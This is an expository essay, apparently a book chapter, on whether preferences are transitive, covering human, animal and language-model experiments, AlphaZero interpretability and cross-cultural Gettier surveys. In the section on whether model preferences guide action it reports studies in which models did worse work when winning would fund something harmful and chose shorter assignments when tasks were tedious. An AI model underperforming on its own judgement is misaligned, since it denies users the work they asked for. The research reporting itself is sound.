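He had selected students who were likely to show cycles, so these figures don't measure how common cycles are. They also depend on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight did when he used smaller steps in the prizes.

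In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened 36 people and kept 15. He matched the differences in ability between each person's applicants to the threshold that person seemed to use. About 31% of the triples in their choices were cyclic. His rule predicted 30%, and the best-fitting transitive account predicted 20%.

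### Comparing options one attribute at a time

Ignoring small differences is only one way to produce a cycle. Tversky also analysed people who compare two options one attribute at a time and then add up the advantages. Such a person prefers *x* to *y* when

φ₁(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*)) + … + φₙ(*u*ₙ(*x*) − *u*ₙ(*y*)) > 0,

where *u*ᵢ gives the value of an option on attribute *i*, and φᵢ gives the weight of a difference of a certain size. He proved that with three or more attributes, her preferences are bound to be transitive only if a difference twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. In that case she could have scored each option separately and reached the same choices. With two attributes, the weights for both must follow the same curve, apart from a change of units. With one attribute, she is always transitive.

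Unfamiliar minds might also compare options one attribute at a time, because there are good reasons to do so. It is easier to compare two applicants' intelligence than to decide how much stability would make up for a lack of it, and an option that is better in every respect is easy to spot. But if a mind compares options this way and doesn't weight differences in strict proportion to their size, its preferences will contain a cycle once it meets enough options. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) compares Tversky's threshold rule with a smoother version in which every difference counts for something, and both can produce cycles.

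Tversky doubted that such behaviour was irrational. He thought people use these rules as approximations, which usually serve them well because the world, unlike his gambles, is not designed to exploit the rules' weaknesses.

### Why a cycle is hard to prove

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky said that a person prefers one option to another if she chooses it more than half the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows why this definition can mislead.

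A student keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She always chooses the one closer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building each day. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, so her preferences look cyclic.

| Day | Closest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
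| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

She has a transitive ranking every day. The cycle appears only when the student adds the days together.

Regenwetter and colleagues use a test that allows for changes of this kind. If a person always has some ranking, however often it changes, her choices must satisfy the triangle inequality:

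P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose each preference counts as 1 on occasions when she has it and 0 when she doesn't. The total for an occasion is the value for A over B, plus the value for B over C, minus the value for A over C. If she prefers A to B and B to C, her ranking also puts A above C, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If she lacks either of the first two preferences, the total is at most 1. The average over many occasions therefore can't exceed 1. If she preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same occasion, the total would be 2.

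The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He fails, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If he always had a ranking, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

Five gambles give 20 such inequalities, and the participant's figures above violate six of them. For gambles a, c and e, for example, the total is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But 20 choices per pair give only a rough estimate of how often a person would choose each gamble. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that someone who always had a ranking would break the limits by this much by chance about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight participants failed their test by more than chance could easily explain. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found in 1985 that, with the correct statistics,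 only one participant significantly failed Tversky's own test.

Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students made each comparison 20 times for three sets of gambles: Tversky's set with prizes in modern dollars, a set with equal average payouts, and a set whose prizes were gift certificates for things like sandwiches and film rentals. One student failed the test significantly, in both cash sets. That makes two failures in 54 tests, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test was also reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of 1,000 simulated choosers whose habits broke the inequalities.

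The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected to this approach in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011). Two of his examples, from *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), show that the test can go wrong in both directions:

- A person always ranks X above Y and Y above Z. She gives the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time for X and Y, 10% for Y and Z, and 30% for X and Z. Her choices have the same frequencies as the second adviser's, so she fails despite having a fixed, transitive ranking.
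- Another person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X a third of the time. A third of the time she has the reverse cycle, and otherwise she ranks X first, Y second and Z third. Her total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, so she passes, although her preferences are usually cyclic.

Most people's choices in the new data are therefore compatible with transitive preferences, but their preferences may still not be transitive. To find out whether they are, researchers need to know more than how often a person chooses each option.

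### Recent estimates for people

Repeating a question within a few minutes helps researchers estimate how often a person slips when answering. If her preferences stay the same over that time, a change of answer means that one of the two answers was a slip. Someone who slips with probability *e* each time will give two different answers with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If her answers differ 18% of the time, then *e* is 10%, and a researcher can use this to infer her probable preferences from her answers.

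Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, gave 100 people 11 sets of three lotteries and asked for every choice twice. In each lottery, three prizes were equally likely. One set, in pounds, was:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always took the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a cycle. In this set, 59 people chose in a cycle the first time, but all in the opposite direction, taking Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Of these, 26 repeated the cycle the second time, and another eight reversed all three choices.

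Changing rankings can't explain this result. If people made no mistakes, and each choice came from a fresh random draw among transitive rankings, at most a third of the patterns would be cycles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, also allowed for mistakes by estimating an error rate for each question. He concluded that 51% of the people truly had this cyclic preference, although his model fitted the set poorly, so the exact figure is doubtful. The estimates were 34% and 38% in two other sets and zero in three, and the average over all 11 sets was 18%. The direction of the cycle fits regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had.

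In a 2021 study, Birnbaum asked 22 people to choose between lotteries of this type, repeating each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most of them answered as people with transitive preferences would, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time. Fourteen of the 22 changed their preferences during the study, so a person may have cyclic preferences at one time but not at another.

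Researchers can also use response times to separate preferences from mistakes. People usually decide more slowly, and make more mistakes, when they are close to indifferent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, therefore count a preference for *x* over *y* as revealed only if, for every time limit, the person chose *x* within the limit at least as often as *y*. They prove that, provided harder choices take longer, no form of noise can produce this pattern when the person really prefers *y*.

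They applied the method to two older experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. For each person, they looked at the loops of options in which every preference was revealed. On average, 19% of a person's loops were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Everybody in the first experiment had at least a few cyclic loops. In the second, some people had none, and for others up to half of the loops were cyclic.

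Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence, but that seems too strong. Their proof concerns a person's long-run habits, which an experiment can only estimate. One participant whose preferences they classify as cyclic made these choices:

| Chosen | Rejected | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
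| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

With 20 choices per pair, 60% is 12 choices. A fair coin flipped 20 times would land heads 12 or more times in about a quarter of such runs. The response times suggest the same preferences as the choices, but they come from the same 20 trials.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found some violations of transitivity, even by the standards of Regenwetter and colleagues. The violations were much rarer when the display made it easier to weigh up each option as a whole. This agrees with Tversky's analysis, since a person who gives each option its own score can't produce a cycle.

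The measured rate of intransitive choice in people varies between experiments. *Risky decision making* notes that several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) puts the average rate of violations due to transitivity at 7.7%, not counting direct contradictions between two choices. With lotteries designed to produce cycles, between a sixth and a third of people seem to have cyclic preferences, and perhaps half do with the most effective set. Transitivity describes most human choices fairly well, but some people depart from it in ways that are hard to explain as carelessness.

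### Monkeys, birds and insects

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) tested whether two rhesus monkeys chose as if they were maximising utility. Each option was a combination of two drinks, such as a lot of one juice and a little of another. The researchers repeated the choices many times to work out how much of one drink a monkey would give up for more of the other. The monkeys' preferences between combinations were transitive, and their choices stayed consistent when the researchers added options. Two highly trained animals are a small sample, but the result shows that a primate does not need language to make orderly trade-offs.

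Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*, offered 12 jays one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins 42 cm in, or three raisins 56 cm in. The birds tended to choose one raisin over two, and two over three, but not one over three. This resembles the behaviour of Tversky's students, with distance in place of the prize and the number of raisins in place of the chance of winning. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their own test to Waite's data, four of the 12 birds still failed it significantly, whereas none of the five people in a comparable experiment did.

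Shafir (1994) used a similar design for honeybees. He built artificial flowers in which the larger amounts of sugar solution were deeper and so harder to reach. Some bees preferred the shallower of two flowers adjacent in depth, but preferred the deepest flower to the shallowest. Regenwetter and colleagues object that Shafir and Waite both concentrated on one possible cycle and tested each pair separately rather than the whole pattern at once. Waite's result partly holds up under their stricter test, but Shafir's is harder to assess.

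Hunger is another problem. Experimenters can describe a choice to a person, but an animal has to learn about the options by trying them, which may leave it better fed in one part of an experiment than in another. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) found that starlings seemed to choose inconsistently when their energy reserves differed between tests. When the researchers removed the difference, the inconsistency disappeared. According to a press release in Lab Manager about a paper on research methods, scientists who called animals rational or irrational have usually had too little evidence.

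Insects can also make consistent choices. Arbuthnott and colleagues (2017) let male fruit flies choose between females from different inbred lines, and the males' choices formed a transitive ranking. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) cites this experiment as a precedent for testing language models in the same way.

### A worm and a slime mould

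The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Katzen and colleagues (2023) held single worms in a tiny channel where two streams of liquid met, each carrying a different kind of bacteria. A worm could swing its head from one stream to the other, and electrodes recorded each swallow. The researchers varied the density of the bacteria, which was like changing the price of food, because a worm needed more swallows to get the same amount of food from a less dense stream.

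The researchers then checked the worms' meals against a standard test from economics. If the worms eat meal *x* at one set of densities when they could have eaten meal *y*, they should not eat *y* at another set of densities when they could have eaten *x* and more besides. The worms passed, so they behaved as if they were maximising some utility function. They had learned some of their preferences from experience, and this learning depended on dopamine.

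The result is impressive for such a small nervous system, but it is little evidence of transitivity. As *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* points out, transitivity adds nothing to this kind of test when there are only two goods. If no two of the worms' choices contradict each other, the whole set is free of cycles. An experiment would need at least three foods to find a worm whose choices were consistent in every pair but cyclic overall.

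The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. It can spread over several centimetres, and it feeds by growing towards food and flowing around it. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, gave pieces of slime mould a choice between foods that varied in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Light harms slime moulds, so they had to trade nutrition against safety. The slime moulds' preferences formed a transitive ranking.

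But the slime moulds did not have a fixed value for each food. They had no clear preference between a weak oat mixture in the dark and a richer one in the light. After the researchers added an even weaker mixture in the dark, they favoured the original dark option. Adding a clearly worse gamble causes the same kind of reversal in people, and it can occur without any cycle in preferences. Latty and Beekman suggest that all organisms may value options by comparing them. If they are right, this would be more widespread than either cycles or a fixed scale of value.

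### Consistency without the idea of consistency

These experiments show that a creature can choose fairly consistently without language, reflection or even a brain. They don't show whether consistency increases or decreases with intelligence. The jays and bees faced options much like Tversky's, which tend to produce cycles, while the worms had only two foods. A fair comparison would give every species equally difficult choices.

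The organisms are also related. The ancestors of slime moulds probably separated from those of animals more than a billion years ago, long before the bee and human lines split. But they all inherited basic cell machinery from a common ancestor, and they all have to find food. If their consistency comes from something very old that they share, then monkeys, flies and slime moulds are closer to one observation than to three. If it evolved separately in each line, it is better evidence that other minds would develop it too. The choices look the same either way, so only studying the underlying mechanisms could settle this.

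Most of the experiments also involve food, where animals are under especially strong pressure to choose consistently. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an animal would rank things it rarely has to choose between.

The slime mould's mechanism suggests that consistent choice may require very little. Its body pulses, faster near food and more slowly in light, and it tends to flow towards the parts that pulse faster. If each place has its own pulse rate, that rate works like a score, and the choices will be transitive. A pair of scales can also rank objects reliably by weight without accepting any principle.

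A creature holds transitivity as a norm only if it treats a cycle in its own preferences as a mistake. Tversky's participants did this. Most told him that people's preferences are transitive and should be. Some found it hard to believe that their own choices had formed a cycle, and a few in the second experiment asked to see his records. One who saw the evidence said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after Tversky explained the threshold rule, this participant called it a reasonable way to choose.

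People sometimes act on the norm of transitivity as well. Tversky cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who found that people tended to revise their choices when they saw that those choices formed a cycle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of choice they wanted to follow, including transitivity, and then showed them where their choices had broken those rules. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. So people can accept transitivity as a norm even when their choices violate it, whereas a slime mould can make transitive choices without accepting any such norm.

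None of the animal experiments tested whether animals treat transitivity as a norm. To test this in a jay, a researcher would have to make the bird aware that its choices form a cycle, then see whether it changed them even when doing so gained it no extra raisins. It is also unclear how natural the norm is for people. Tversky claimed only that "college undergraduates at least" see transitivity as a principle of logic, and undergraduates have spent years in school learning to put numbers in order.

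## Evidence from artificial systems

Monkeys, jays and slime moulds inherited their basic machinery from a common ancestor, so their choices can't show what a mind without that ancestry would do. Artificial systems don't share that ancestry and, whether or not they count as minds, are the only non-biological decision-makers available for study. Researchers can also ask them the same question thousands of times.

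Artificial systems are a poor sample of possible minds, because the most capable ones, language models, learn from human writing. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes shopping advice, league tables and textbooks explaining that preferences should be transitive. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers, often through a second model that gives each answer a single score, and choices based on a single score are transitive. So if a language model has transitive preferences, the reason may be that any capable mind would have them, that people write as though their own preferences were transitive, or that engineers built the assumption into its training.

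### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed each model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

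Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them. They then fitted a model in which the score of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μₓ with a spread of σₓ. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the fitted scores also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking describes the model well. As a separate check, they drew triples of outcomes at random and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle.

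| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Left-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Triples forming a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The first figure for random answers is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues give the cycle rates as logarithms, which are converted here. They also write that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with their figure for GPT-4o. Still, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, clearly tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.79 between the score and the logarithm of the cycle rate. In the larger models, the researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity as it processed the description.

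These results rule out random answering, but a random triple is an easy test. It might be a coffee mug, $5,000 and an asteroid strike, which almost anyone would rank consistently. Tversky found cycles with gambles that differed only slightly, so we can't compare GPT-4o's 2.5% with the human rates from experiments like his. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also found few cycles in economic choices, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But when two options were nearly identical, some models tended to choose by position.

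Two further findings point to human text as a source of the preferences. The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text explains this. If so, the models' agreement is weaker evidence of what any reasoning mind would prefer than agreement between independent minds would be. GPT-4o also discounted future money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. People tend to do the same, which can lead them to reverse a choice as the date approaches. Rationality doesn't require hyperbolic discounting, so the model more likely picked it up from people than arrived at it independently.

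### When the order of the options matters

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. With $10,000 it picked the money in either order, and with $1,000 it picked the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices.

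The car example doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, because the changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large. A small bonus, such as an extra $10, could show which it is.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat the same behaviour as incoherence. They tested 20 models from ten companies, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model chose between two questions or two pieces of office work, then had to start on the one it chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of question (correlation −0.67). When models that strongly favoured one position were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for office work, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore reflect better models being less likely to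 answer by position.

Order had a larger effect on moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each model judged six sets of stories with the options in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices in total. In 36 of them, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only eight still did when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

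This is far from random, since coin tosses would produce a full ranking of seven principles only about once in 416 tries. But a ranking that changes when the two options swap places is a poor guide to what a model values. The models also answered without first writing out their reasoning, and writing it out might have made them more consistent.

Averaging, which Mazeika and colleagues rely on, can create a ranking that was never there. Suppose a model compares A, B and C in two sets of stories:

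| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, it usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the second, these preferences are reversed. On average, it ranks A first, B second and C third. Wasson and colleagues found something similar in real models. After averaging, four of the five models had a full ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the separate sets.

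### Several rankings in one model

Averaging can also create cycles, as it did with the adviser who preferred whichever meeting place was closest that day. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that language models are like the adviser, in that a model contains several transitive rankings and each answer comes from one of them. They trace this to the millions of people whose writing the model learned from.

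Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and comparing the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Their choices were tested against a stricter rule than transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

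The strict rule assumes that every option's score is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ between options. Suppose the score of X averages 2 with a spread of 3, while the scores of Y and Z stay very close to 1 and 0. X then beats Y about 63% of the time and Z about 75% of the time, but Y beats Z almost always. This breaks the rule even though the average scores rank the three options clearly. Unequal noise could explain some of the violations, but not a cycle like the one involving the athlete.

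A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. The effective number of rankings for the runaway car ranged from one in Gemma 4 31B to almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the number was also almost five for one model on city populations, and authors don't have conflicting values about those. Ignorance, or a mixture of rough clues, seems a better explanation for that result. Chawla and colleagues also mention that comparing options along several dimensions can produce cycles, and their results don't rule this out.

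### Whether the preferences guide action

A forced choice produces an answer whether or not it reflects a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked about the value of lives on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and the scores for different countries were more uniform. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared.

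In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. With neutral answers excluded, a model's ranking of values better predicted its forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For one large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

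Neutral answers aren't necessarily more honest, since developers may have trained models not to rank human lives. How models act is a better test of their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings of outcomes, which predicted 94% of the choices not used to build them. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low if its work won.

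Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The judges could detect effort, because they preferred work that followed an instruction to try hard 77% of the time. Models did do worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The result shows that a ranking which predicts a model's answers may not affect how well it works. The rankings could still be meaningful, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard whatever charity the sponsor supported.

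Wang and colleagues found that some preferences did affect models' behavior. Models chose the shorter of two assignments more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The researchers doubt that developers trained for this. But the preference could still come from human text, since people have written a great deal about avoiding dull work, and the study couldn't compare the models with versions that had learned only from text.

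### Learning chess without human games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoids part of the problem because it learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. If it arrived at the same concepts as human players, it did so without copying them.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked in AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players use, such as material balance, king safety and piece mobility. They calculated a value for each concept in many positions, then checked whether a simple formula could recover those values from the activity in each layer of the network. They repeated this at many stages of training to see when each concept appeared.

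Many of the concepts were recoverable, and most appeared during training. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces ended up close to those in beginners' books. But AlphaZero started with a wide range of opening moves and narrowed it, whereas human players began with a few favourites and gradually tried others.

AlphaZero provides better evidence of convergence than language models do, because it had no human examples to copy. The evidence is still limited, because people invented chess and its rules make it hard to win without treating a queen as worth more than a pawn. The method used to look for concepts in the network could also find only those the researchers already had, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

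In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They searched for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from a worse one. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles of the same kind. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the gain, but the experiment suggests that AlphaZero had found ideas that experts lacked and could learn.

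Neither study is evidence about transitivity. AlphaZero estimates its expected result from a position as a single number, and its designers built it to favor moves that lead to high numbers, so its tendency to choose transitively was built in rather than learned.

### Do different networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, researchers put matching items through two networks, such as pictures through one and their captions through the other, and check whether both networks represent the same items as similar to each other.

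According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since found much weaker evidence for the strongest version of the hypothesis. A network's size can affect measures of similarity, and when they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, though agreement about close neighbours remained. For example, two networks might both place foxes near wolves and dogs but disagree about whether foxes are closer to ships or to mountains.

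Even this local agreement may come from human choices. We decide what to photograph and what to mention in the caption, so pictures and text both record what interests us. A stronger test would compare networks that learned from different sensors in places where nobody had chosen what to record. If they still agreed, the cause would more likely be the world itself, or the scarcity of simple ideas that Minsky described.

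### Distinctions that humans lack

Networks could also converge on something that people can't understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* defines a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Such a distinction would be more alien than AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas, which grandmasters could learn. Schut and colleagues would probably have missed a xeno-representation, because they kept only patterns they could teach.

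The paper gives a formal argument that some ways of dividing up an idealised network's internal states have no description in a human language. Every such description is a finite string of symbols, so we could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. If the network's activity can vary continuously, there are too many ways of dividing up its states to fit in any such list, even an infinite one.

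This proves less than it may seem to, because most of those divisions are arbitrary and a network would have no use for them. A real computer also has a finite number of states, so we could in principle describe any division of them by listing the states in each part, though the list might be far too long to understand. The paper accepts that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions humans lack.

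Such experiments are possible because researchers can locate a pattern in a model without understanding it. They can record when it is active, change it, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Most current methods instead start from a human label, such as "truthful" or "refusal", and look for activity that matches it. These methods will mainly find human concepts, so their success is little evidence that a model has no others.

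AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. AI systems now prove major open theorems, although as recently as March 2026 Klowden and Tao, in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, thought deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous system. They also observed that models were solving increasingly complicated problems without directly reproducing human habits such as testing special cases first. But the models learned from human proofs, so their success shows that they can work within human mathematics, not that they would have invented it.

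### A learner raised without people

The most useful experiment would be to raise a capable learner without human language or human preference data. AlphaZero comes closest among these systems, but it learns only a board game and has a single score built in. The new learner would need a rich simulated world with food, dangers, materials and other learners. Its designers would have to select learners by survival and reproduction, without giving each outcome a number to maximise. Such numbers would already rank the outcomes transitively, so the experiment could not test whether transitive preferences develop without being built in.

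Researchers could then offer it choices among three or more options that differed only slightly, as Tversky did, while keeping its future prospects fixed. They could run many such worlds and vary one thing at a time:

- In some worlds, switching between options would use up energy, and in others it would be free. If cycles disappeared only where switching was costly, this would support the money-pump explanation.
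- Some learners would have plenty of memory and others very little. If cycles were rarer in learners with little memory, this would suggest that transitivity spreads because a ranking is a compact way to store choices.
- Some learners would have noisy parts and others reliable ones. If only the noisy learners had cycles, this would support Tsetsos and colleagues' account.

Researchers could also show a learner its own cyclic choices, which would be hard to do with a jay. If the learner corrected them without being rewarded for it, it would have some version of the norm that Tversky's students accepted, without having read about it. Researchers could use the same worlds to test whether learners start to count or to divide their surroundings into objects.

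People would still choose the physics of the world, the learning method and the tests, so a thousand learners in similar worlds might agree only because their designers had similar ideas. The worlds would therefore have to differ in important ways, for instance by having few solid objects or no lasting individuals. An unfamiliar concept might also be hard to recognise in such a learner, since the learner would have no human words for it.

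## Whether philosophical puzzles come from human intuitions

The easiest way to test how far philosophy depends on psychology, until someone raises a learner without human language, is to compare people with one another. If people who grew up with different languages and traditions judged philosophical cases differently, we would have little reason to expect other species to judge them as we do.

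### How a case becomes evidence

Philosophers often test a theory by describing a case and asking what seems true of it. Many long accepted that a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two imaginary cases in which a belief met all three conditions but did not seem to be knowledge, and other philosophers soon invented many more. Machery, Stich and colleagues used the following case in a survey in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015).

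Paul Jones's wife, Mary, is usually home by six, but at ten she has not arrived and isn't answering her phone. Paul calls the local hospitals. University Hospital confirms that it has a patient called Mary Jones, who was hurt in a car crash, and he sets off at once. The patient is a different Mary Jones. But Paul's wife had a heart attack as she was leaving work, and doctors are treating her at another hospital a few miles away.

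Paul correctly believes, on good evidence, that his wife is in hospital. Most philosophers judge that he doesn't know it, because he is right only by luck. If that judgment is correct, knowledge requires more than justified true belief. Philosophers have proposed dozens of extra conditions, but none has won wide acceptance.

The judgement about Paul works here like an observation in science. It counts against any theory that conflicts with it, so it matters who shares the judgement.

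### The stolen Buick

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave Rutgers University undergraduates a similar case. Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill's car is American or "only believes" it.

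| Students' background | Number | Said Bob "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, though he doesn't know this. Asked whether he knows the temperature, 32% of 189 Western students and 12% of 25 East Asian students said yes. Answers also varied with education. In one case, a man had evidence that nicotine pills are harmless, which tobacco companies could have faked but didn't. 12 of the 24 people who had never been to college said he knew the pills were harmless, compared with 6 of the 35 who had. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers who appeal to what "we" would say are doing "ethno-epistemology", the study of one group's idea of knowledge.

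The result about Bob started a long debate, but it came from very small groups. Two later teams failed to find the difference, though one changed the possible answers and the other surveyed people mainly in Britain. *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, by Kim and Yuan, therefore used the original wording with students in the same region of the United States as the original study. They found that 85.4% of 82 East Asian students and 86.2% of 58 white students said that Bob only believes it. The East Asian students answered in much the same way whether or not English was their first language.

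This is good evidence that the original difference was a fluke, but weaker evidence that cultures agree, because all the students were at Yale and answered in English.

### Gettier cases in other languages

Machery and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They asked two questions about each case. The first was whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. The second was whether he knew, or felt as if he knew but didn't actually know. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of people said the character didn't know, depending on the country and the case, and the countries did not differ significantly.

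On the simpler question, about two-thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said that the person in the story knew. The researchers suspect this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* does not always separate knowing from believing. This is plausible, because far more Bengali speakers denied knowledge in the Gettier cases than in an ordinary case of knowledge. But the second question may also have prompted people by suggesting that Paul only felt as if he knew. The researchers also excluded anyone who thought one of the characters had no good reason for a belief, which removed more than half of the sample. They had to, because a Gettier case requires a justified belief, but the exclusion could hide differences in what people count as a good reason.

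In a later, larger survey, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,230 people to Paul's story, in 23 countries and 17 languages. On the simpler question, people in 15 of the countries were more likely than the French to deny that Paul knew. The odds of denying it were about four and a half times as high in Brazil as in France. They were also about twice as high among people who solved three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers as among people who solved none. The researchers had earlier suggested that all humans share an innate core of ideas about knowledge, but now thought they might have suggested this too soon, because they had tested only four large industrial societies.

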